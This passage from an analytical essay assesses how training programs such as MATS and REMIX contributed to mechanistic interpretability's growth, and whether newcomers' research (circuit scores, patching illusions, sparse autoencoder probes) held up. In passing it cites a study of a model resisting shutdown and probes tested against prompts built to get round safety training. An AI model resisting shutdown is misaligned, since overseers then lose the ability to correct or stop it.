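People who are still in the field have more reason to answer such a survey than people who have left. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked on alignment. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply had stayed, to 90%, if all of them had. MATS says in its later advertisement that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, so the true share is probably nearer the top of this range. But someone who moved from interpretability to testing models for dangerous abilities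 would still count as having stayed.

The survey also asked about publications, and again 78% said that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is weaker evidence of the program's effect than it seems, for several reasons.

The 78% presumably refers to the 49 respondents (68% of the 72) who had published any alignment research, which makes it about 38 people, or 53% of everyone who replied. It can't refer to all 72, because that would be 56 people, more than had published.

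The wording is also loose. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that they would not have written the paper can truthfully answer "possibly". MATS combined these people with those who answered "probably", and its summary doesn't say how many chose each. If the 38 people had, on average, a 40% chance of not publishing without MATS, the program would be responsible for about 15 of their publications. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which could be major research or a few pages of notes.

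Most importantly, a paper written in a program doesn't show that the program brought its author into the field. A trainee who wrote a paper on attention heads at MATS might otherwise have written a different one at a university. The survey summary doesn't report how many alumni would have stayed out of the field without the program. Thirty percent said they would have taken part without any stipend, which suggests that they were determined to do this work and might have found another way in.

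Individual comments are mixed. One person wrote, "If not for MATS I likely wouldn't have gone into technical research". Another found the experience slightly negative overall and said it had slowed their involvement in AI safety.

A second MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents but doesn't help much. According to the accompanying analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply, so the results are an upper bound on the program's effect. The employer figures are also hard to believe. In the most recent cohort, all 18 respondents supposedly worked at a leading AI company, and 94% at an AI safety organisation.

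The answers about how MATS helped are more useful. Thirty-two people credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills could increase the amount of research done. A résumé or a reference mostly helps one candidate get a job ahead of another, which doesn't enlarge the field if the employer would have hired somebody anyway.

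### An estimate

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the field's growth came from these routes. The calculation here is original, and some of its inputs are guesses:

$$\text{share of growth} = \frac{T \times s \times c}{G}$$

$T$ is the number of people who trained in mechanistic interpretability through one of the routes, and $s$ is the share of them who stayed in the field. $c$ is the share of those stayers who would not otherwise have entered it, and $G$ is the field's growth in full-time researchers.

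| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS trainees in the subject | 89 | 125 | 165 |
| REMIX participants | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| ARENA participants who chose the subject | 12 | 23 | 35 |
| People who came through the list or hackathons | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| Total without double counting ($T$) | 111 | 178 | 265 |
| Stayed ($s$) | 36% | 60% | 80% |
| Would not otherwise have entered ($c$) | 20% | 35% | 53% |
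| Additional researchers | 8 | 37 | 112 |
| Growth of the field ($G$) | 220 | 180 | 140 |
| **Routes' share of growth** | **4%** | **21%** | **80%** |

The MATS row shows 20%, 28% and 37% of the program's 446 trainees. The REMIX row is Redwood's planned range. The ARENA row shows 10%, 20% and 30% of its 115 participants, which are guesses at the share who went into interpretability. For the list and hackathons, the high case assumes one new researcher for each of the 23 problems with recorded work.

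All three cases remove a percentage of the total to correct for double counting. The low case removes 15%, the share of MATS alumni in the fellowship dataset who had done another program first. The high case removes 3%, the share who had moved between MATS and ARENA. The middle case removes 10%.

The low figure for people who stayed is the 36% floor from the 2024 survey, and the high figure is the 80% that MATS advertises. For $c$, the high case counts every "possibly" and "probably" in that survey as a definite yes, and the low case gives each a 40% chance of being a yes. Both cases treat a publication that would not have happened as a person who would not have entered the field. The growth figures come from the counts of researchers above.

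The high case can't be right, because it implies that 212 former trainees were doing interpretability research in a field of about 200 people, some of whom were there before the programs began. Either many trainees moved to other subjects or the field is bigger than Nanda thinks, and either would lower the result. Even if all 140 additional researchers had come through a program or list, and 53% of them would not otherwise have entered the field, the programs and lists would explain only about half of the growth.

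The low case combines the most pessimistic value of every input, so it is unlikely too. The middle case is more plausible, but its inputs are mostly midpoints. If $c$ were 20% and the other inputs stayed the same, the result would fall from 21% to 12%. Knowing more about what trainees would otherwise have done would improve the estimate more than counting them more accurately.

The formula also leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. If a laboratory has money for five researchers and hires a MATS graduate as one of them, someone else would have filled that place without MATS, so the field would have been the same size, though perhaps with a weaker researcher in that job. But the routes also helped people who never enrolled in a program. ARENA's exercises are free online, and many researchers with no connection to any program use TransformerLens. The table does not count a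 doctoral student who taught herself from these materials.

### Other reasons for the growth

Companies created many of the new jobs. Anthropic and Goodfire together employ 69 of the 122 people in the table of organisations. Anthropic had both commercial and safety reasons to hire. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that companies avoid using AI in high-stakes financial work partly because nobody can set firm limits on how a model will behave. Lenders may also have a legal duty to explain mortgage decisions.

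Such companies don't necessarily need training programs to find staff. According to a forum post about early careers, *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, they fill engineering roles largely from among their existing employees, who already know the company's systems. Most participants in MATS's spring 2024 extension had hoped to join a leading AI company, but when MATS reviewed the extension, it found no clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. More got in later, and by 2025 seven of Nanda's former trainees were doing interpretability research at such companies. This is a noticeable contribution, but they probably make up only a small part of the companies' teams.

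MATS alumni also created jobs by starting organisations. Timaeus, Simplex and Decode Research, which all have alumni among their founders, employ 12 of the 65 people at interpretability organisations founded since 2023, or 18%. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists Apollo Research, with 19 staff, under testing, but it had an interpretability team for much of this period. Counting all 19 as interpretability staff would raise the share to 37%. These figures are close to the middle estimate, but they measure something different, since they include every job at the organisations alumni founded and leave out the people MATS supplied to other employers.

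Public interest in language models rose at almost the same time as the routes appeared. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month of the first interpretability hackathon, and Nanda's list followed in December. Timing alone therefore can't separate the effects of the routes from those of chatbots. Khanbayov and Kurban think demand from the language-model boom sustains mechanistic interpretability, since people have more need to understand models used in medicine or law. They don't test this, but it fits the calculation that language models' popularity could account for 38 of the 87 additional papers.

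The field's growth might also have made the programs more popular. MATS said in 2024 that interpretability attracted more interest from applicants than any other subject. These applicants had chosen the subject before they arrived, perhaps because they had read about it online or had used ChatGPT and wondered how it worked. MATS offered them a mentor and money for work they already wanted to do.

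Free access to models was necessary for much of this work but can't explain the growth alone. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and a year later the field still had only a handful of researchers. Later open models were far more capable, so outsiders could study behaviour that GPT-2 lacks, such as refusing harmful requests or reasoning step by step. Nanda told Wiblin that someone outside a big laboratory could have done his team's study of why a model resisted being shut down, using a good open model.

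Academic NLP groups supplied papers, students and supervisors without any help from the programs or lists. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of how NLP researchers cite interpretability work, notes that interpretability publications had been increasing for several years. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from academic NLP, attribute much of the recent growth in interpretability research to the newcomers in mechanistic interpretability. They also call MATS a "key point of entry" for people from outside machine learning. They had no obvious reason to flatter the program, and they complain in their paper that the newcomers often reinvented older methods.

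### Looking for former trainees among the authors

A better test would be to sample researchers and count how many had been through a program. Nobody appears to have done this for the workshop or the most cited papers, but two small samples give a rough idea.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list 11 milestones in the field, seven of which date from 2022 or 2023. At least one of the seven, ACDC, came out of a training program or open-problem list. Another, the study of the indirect object circuit, predates REMIX. The list stops in 2023, before most trainees had much time to publish.

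The 2025 review of the field's open problems has about 30 authors. At least three of them (Bloom, Conmy and Hoogland) trained at MATS, and a fourth lists MATS as an affiliation. Together they make up about one in eight of the authors. The review's organisers wanted established researchers, so former trainees are probably a smaller share of its authors than of the field as a whole. But the three who trained at MATS were successful enough to be invited, and might have done well without a program.

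## Whether research by newcomers held up

Bringing more people into a field only helps if their research is sound. Research is more convincing when other people can repeat its results and when its explanations hold up under tests designed to disprove them. It is a weaker sign of quality when other researchers build on the work or expert reviewers accept it for a conference.

Work connected with the training programs does well on the weaker signs of reliability. Leading machine-learning conferences accepted the indirect object study, the ACDC paper and the sparse autoencoder paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and all three led to much further research. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the indirect object circuit the most studied language-model circuit. But reviewers seldom rerun experiments, and a result can be popular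 and wrong. Stricter tests gave more mixed results, and trainees ran some of the most important tests.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference on the John and Mary sentences. Joseph Miller and colleagues wanted to know how much of that figure came from the circuit and how much from the testing method. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Miller was at MATS by early 2025, but he wrote this paper at FAR AI, an AI safety research group, with two independent researchers.

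One choice is how to replace the activations outside the circuit. Mean ablation uses averages over many other sentences, and resample ablation uses the activations from one other sentence at a time. As in the original study, the other sentences contain three unrelated names.

The choice can change the score, as an invented example shows. Suppose one name mover head normally puts 90% of its attention on "Mary" and 10% on "John", a gap of 80 points, and the logit difference is proportional to that gap. Heads outside the circuit also shift its attention a little, towards "Mary" in some sentences and "John" in others. Under mean ablation these shifts cancel out. The head puts 88% on "Mary" and 12% on "John", a gap of 76 points, so the circuit scores 76/80, or 95%.

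Under resample ablation, the pushes come from one sentence at a time and don't cancel. Half the time the push is towards "Mary", and the split becomes 98 to 2. The other half of the time, an equally strong push towards "John" makes it 50 to 50. The average gap is (96 + 0)/2, or 48 points, and the same circuit scores 60%. The two pushes have unequal effects because attention that is already close to 100% can fall much further than it can rise.

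The real circuit behaves similarly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) retested it with three kinds of replacement. Their score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model's average logit difference, and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything ablated. They also checked how often the circuit chose the same name as the model, separately for sentences the model got right and those it got wrong.

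| What replaces the rest of the model | Score | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages (mean ablation) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Another sentence's activations (resample ablation) | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants tuned to match the model's output | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

Neither of the first two scores is simply the correct one. Replacing activations with averages removes interference that the circuit would meet in normal use, while using activations from another sentence adds information about names that aren't in the original. The choice of replacement also affects what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues point out that setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the part that supplies it. Averages over similar sentences preserve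 that information, so the circuit can leave that part out.

They found that smaller decisions also affected the score. It rose when they cut the connections between heads rather than whole heads, and fell when they replaced activations at every word position. In the version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

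Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the differences first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real data. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit and the model behave quite differently on many sentences.

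A more basic gap is that the circuit explains how GPT-2 small succeeds but not why it sometimes fails. The model rarely chooses the wrong name, and when it does, the circuit usually chooses the right one (last column of the table). Under resample ablation, the circuit reproduces more of the model's errors, but partly because it performs worse in general. It also disagrees with the model on almost 9% of the sentences that the model gets right.

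Zhang and colleagues then searched for what was missing and added 63 combinations of a head and a word position to the circuit. They tested it on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The original circuit reproduced 32 of those errors, and the larger one reproduced 169. But the larger circuit agreed with the model on about 106 fewer of the other sentences (a drop of 0.41 percentage points), so overall agreement hardly changed. The missing heads do help produce the errors, but including them makes the explanation much more complicated.

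In one case, a better test improved the reputation of work from a training program. The ACDC team had tried their algorithm on tiny transformers compiled from a written program instead of trained, so the right circuit was known. One connection in such a model carried only information about each token's position. Setting it to zero destroys that information, so the team counted the connection as part of the right circuit. But their algorithm used resample ablation, which replaces a connection's value with its value on another input. The other input has the same positions, so the replacement changed nothing and the algorithm left the connection out. When Miller and colleagues scored the results against the circuit that resampling should find, ACDC and adapted versions of two rival methods all got perfect scores. Conmy, ACDC's first author, helped them reproduce his work.

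Researchers are still finding problems with faithfulness scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size and reports that a score can favour the circuit that is worse at reproducing the intact model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a related weakness: the circuit found can change substantially when the examples used to find it are replaced with equivalent ones.

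### A false positive that two trainees explained

Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange were MATS trainees when they examined a newer form of activation patching, in which researchers patch a single direction within a component's activations, hoping to find exactly where a model stores one piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can appear to work on a direction the model doesn't use.

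They began with a network small enough to check by hand. It has three hidden units and outputs whatever number it receives. The first unit copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero and has an output weight of 2. The third copies the input and has an output weight of 1, so it alone determines the output. For an input of 3, the units are (3, 0, 3) and the output is 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

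Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the activations $h$ to

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $h'$ holds the activations from another input. Take 5 as the other input, so that $h'$ is (5, 0, 5), and let $v$ be an equal mixture of the first two units. The patch adds 1 to each of them, which gives (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

A researcher would expect this result after finding where the network stores its input. But the third unit, which actually stores the input, still holds 3. The first unit differs between the two inputs but can't affect the output. Patching it together with the second unit uses that difference to activate the second, which can affect the output but normally never changes.

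Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They ran an automatic search for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. In an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had judged unimportant, patching the best direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, made the model slightly better at the task. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, the effect fell to 13.5%.

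They also found a genuine direction in the residual stream. Patching it cut the logit difference by 140.7%, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. The effect was still 127.5% after the same removal. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers have no connection to the output, so a search there has many dimensions that could contribute to a false positive.

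Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), mainly at Stanford, disputed this in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Some of them had developed the search method. They showed that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under the trainees' definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how the trainees had trained and evaluated their directions, but still thought the trainees' paper had moved the field forward.

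Makelov and Lange partly concede the first point in a footnote, where they explain that describing the toy network's hidden units in different coordinates makes the illusory direction the one the network uses to compute its output. They had already argued that doing the same in GPT-2 would mean mixing activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Otherwise, nearly every MLP layer between two communicating heads would have to store the same information in pairs that cancel out, which they found implausible. The dispute is therefore partly about which description of a network is the natural one. Their practical check, removing the disconnected part to see whether the effect remains, is useful whichever side is right.

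### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

With support from MATS, Cunningham and colleagues helped make sparse autoencoders popular in 2023. Two years later, another MATS project tested whether the autoencoders' features were useful for anything that simpler tools couldn't do. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, both at MIT, led the project, with Nanda as the main senior author. Although they were trainees, they already had research experience, as Engels had written papers about the features of language models.

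In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each question, they trained some probes on a language model's raw activations and others on a small number of sparse autoencoder features derived from them. They hoped the features would help in difficult conditions. For example, a probe for front-page headlines trained on only a few examples might easily pick up on a coincidence in the data, but this should be less likely if the probe has to use meaningful concepts.

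Trying many versions of a method and reporting only the best can make it look better than it is. To avoid this, the team picked a method for each dataset using validation data, and only then looked at its result on the test data. They did this with and without sparse autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of clean data, they picked a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes made the average result slightly worse. With scarce or unbalanced data, including them gave no meaningful improvement. Direct comparisons with noisy labels, and with test data unlike the training data, also showed no advantage.

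For example, one feature seemed to represent living rooms but responded to the English phrase rather than the idea. When the team compared random pairs of English examples, one that mentioned a living room and one that didn't, the feature had a higher value on the first in 99% of pairs. When they translated the test sentences into French, this fell to 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

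Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues could not reproduce it, and suggested this was because the earlier work used only one dataset and its probes used every token in a text. In their own collection, the autoencoder probes won on only 2.2% of datasets. When the trainees also used every token, the win rate rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine information from different tokens, so most of the apparent gain had come from comparing the autoencoder probes with weaker ordinary ones.

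In March 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Conmy and McDougall, both former trainees, co-wrote the announcement. The team had trained probes to detect users with harmful intentions, then tested them on new kinds of prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Probes that used sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary ones. The team said this result alone would not have changed its plans, but several other groups had got negative results on different tasks at about the same time.

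Sam Marks of Anthropic objected to part of this conclusion. He thought that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not produce better probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts does not necessarily generalise better. In his view, the experiments showed a limit of interpretability in general more than a fault in this tool. Kantamneni and Engels had called their study a single data point and accepted that sparse autoencoders might be useful for other tasks.

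*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some weights fixed at random values and only the rest trained. On a task of predicting a property from five features, the partly random versions came within 3–8% of the fully trained ones. A good score on such a task is therefore little evidence that training found the model's own concepts, though this doesn't mean that the features are meaningless.

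Trainees helped start a popular line of research on sparse autoencoders, and also helped show that it was delivering less than people had hoped. Many researchers spent months on sparse autoencoders in the meantime, though a test against simple probes was possible much earlier. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

### Easy problems and quick projects

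Shlegeris worried about "streetlight interpretability" when he announced REMIX, and critics outside the programs made the same complaint. Stephen Casper of MIT, who posts as scasper, thinks explaining a network amounts to writing a program that does the same thing as the network, or translating the network from one language into another. He argued that the AI safety community had done "a lot of unproductive work on toy problems" because it didn't understand this.

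The study from REMIX of sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" shows a drawback of choosing easy behaviour. Zhang and colleagues left this task out because GPT-2 small's top answer was always right, so they couldn't test whether the circuit explained the model's mistakes.

An easy, well-studied task is a good place to test methods. Makelov and Lange recognised their false positive in GPT-2 partly because Wang and colleagues had already worked out which components carry name-order information. On an unfamiliar task, a 46.7% result would have looked like a discovery. But this only justifies having a few well-studied examples, and gives newcomers little reason to keep adding similar ones.

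The charge that short projects reward neat stories has less direct evidence behind it. Commenting on Ford's article in the AI newsletter *Transformer*, someone who runs an AI safety program agreed that the field puts too much weight on fast progress. The commenter thought it had a start-up mentality and didn't spend enough time checking its assumptions. This is one person's opinion about AI safety as a whole, but that person has reason to defend such programs.

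A few more weeks of work changed the conclusions of the probing project. A sparse autoencoder feature had found grammar mistakes that human labellers missed in a standard dataset, which would have made an attractive paper. Kantamneni and colleagues then discovered that an ordinary probe could find such mistakes too. Another feature seemed to separate AI-written text from human text, but it was mostly responding to punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, and an ordinary probe revealed this too.

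A team at a weekend hackathon would probably have stopped at the first finding. MATS gives trainees more time and a mentor who can ask for a better comparison. However, only 8% of the alumni it surveyed said the program had made a publication "much higher" in quality.

### Forum posts

Posting on a forum instead of submitting a paper let newcomers publish without peer review, and it also kept their work away from the people best able to criticise it. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many academics who studied the inside of language models didn't know about the forums, chat servers and invitation-only workshops where the newcomers discussed their results. The newcomers may have taken the academics' silence for lack of interest.

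Some forum posts still received more testing than most conference papers. In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak posted about a circuit of eight attention heads they had found in a small transformer, which names the next argument in a Python function's documentation. The ACDC team used the task as a benchmark, and Miller and colleagues later showed that the circuit's score also depended heavily on the ablation method.

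Three years after the post, Zhang and colleagues found that under mean ablation the docstring circuit matched the model's choice on 77.1% of the examples the model got right. Under resample ablation, this fell to 47.2%. Heimersheim and Janiak's circuit was therefore incomplete, but they had described it clearly enough for others to test it.

Forums also suit results that would not make a paper. In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind's team published small investigations, replications and negative results that fell below its usual standard for papers, and its 2025 announcement about sparse autoencoders was a similar collection. The forum's moderators promoted the announcement partly because it reported negative findings, and Marks's objections appear directly below it. Such comments are a fast kind of review, but most commenters belong to the same community as the authors.

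### Older research and repeated work

The strongest criticism is that newcomers ignored older research and so reinvented its methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Yonatan Belinkov, who studies language models at the Technion in Israel, as saying that one paper failed to engage with about five years of work on its subject, including earlier methods that performed better. Teaching materials were partly responsible, because popular tutorials and guides often began their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, and beginners who relied on them could easily miss earlier work.

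This delayed basic checks on sparse autoencoders. Academic researchers had trained probes on language models years earlier and, as Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, soon ran into trouble. By 2019, critics had pointed out that many studies lacked proper comparisons. In a badly designed experiment, a probe could appear to extract more information from random vectors than from a trained model. Researchers who knew this history would have compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes and random versions from the start, but the best-known comparisons of this kind date from 2025 and 2026.

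According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic researchers answered that their detailed explanations gave a deeper understanding of how models behave. This has some merit. Earlier academic work had described what individual attention heads do, and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the discovery of induction heads went further by explaining how two heads work together. But researchers who offer a new kind of explanation still need to use the comparisons that others already knew were necessary.

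Newcomers did get better at crediting and engaging with academic work. Nanda's 2022 guide had credited the ROME paper with activation patching, but the paper he wrote with Makelov and Lange a year later credited the academic work from 2020. It also used a search method from Stanford, and its inventors replied within months. Saphra and Wiegreffe saw similar signs of contact. Academics were speaking at mechanistic workshops, and mechanistic researchers were submitting to the main machine-learning conferences. They said that newcomers still mostly avoided the specialist conferences on language, where reviewers would have known the older work best.

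scasper was worried about terminology for a related reason. He thought that the safety community's work on superposition had produced "generational confusion and insularity", because people who learn a new vocabulary don't find papers that use the old one. They may then spend months repeating what someone else has done.

Repetition can still be useful if people can compare the results. DeepMind's team changed its plans on sparse autoencoders because the results of several independent projects agreed. The main problem with the seven circuit studies was that each used a different procedure, so nobody could tell whether a higher score meant a better circuit or an easier test.

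Shared tools have helped with this. TransformerLens gave beginners and professionals the same way to alter a model's activations. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library that runs many kinds of ablation and is much faster than the original ACDC code, so researchers can report several scores instead of one. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, is a common set of tasks for comparing methods. Zhang and colleagues used it to show that their finding was not limited to the John and Mary sentences. On difficult science questions, for example, a circuit with 1% of one model's connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

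### Whether newcomers did worse than others

Nobody appears to have compared trainees' papers with similar papers by other researchers, so there is no direct measure of whether newcomers' work was better or worse than average.

Established groups had many of the same problems. Anthropic had reported the slight advantage for sparse autoencoder probes that didn't hold up. Marks had also led a study that used sparse autoencoder features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. Deleting words such as "she" later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and said he was less confident that his method would work on harder ones.

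A lab's work can also be hard to check. Anthropic had reported that when Claude writes rhyming poetry, it chooses the rhyme for the next line at the end of the current one. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to repeat this finding on smaller open models. It reproduced the shape of the main graph but didn't find the features for planned words that Anthropic had described. The smaller models may work differently. But Anthropic's report had also left out how strongly the model was steered and how likely each word was without steering, so the later team had to guess both.

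Casper criticized established researchers as well as newcomers. In May 2024, he published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. He wrote in *EIS XIII* (2024) that the paper contained brilliant experiments but fell short of his expectations. He had begun to worry that Anthropic's interpretability work was better explained as a way of appearing safe than as practical safety research.

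These cases show that weak comparisons and fragile measurements were common across the field, so they are hard to blame on the training programs. The cases can't show whether newcomers made such mistakes more often. The best-known trainee papers are a poor sample because strong applicants wrote them, usually with an experienced co-author, and few people hear about the projects that failed. Nanda is an author of both the patching study and the probing study, so their quality may be due as much to him as to MATS. Still, these papers show that trainees with good supervision can find serious faults in methods the whole field uses, including methods their own mentor had promoted.

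A fair comparison would match each trainee paper with one by other researchers on the same subject and from the same year. It would have to include forum posts and unfinished projects, or it would compare only successes. Someone who didn't know which papers came from trainees would then rerun the experiments and try stronger baselines. Matching papers by senior author would also help separate the effect of a program from that of a good mentor.

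Rerunning that many experiments by hand would take a lot of work, but software could do some of it. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents a way to evaluate interpretability research by running its code and checking whether the results support the conclusions, can be reproduced, and apply more widely. It tests this method on three groups of projects, two produced by AI agents and one by human researchers.
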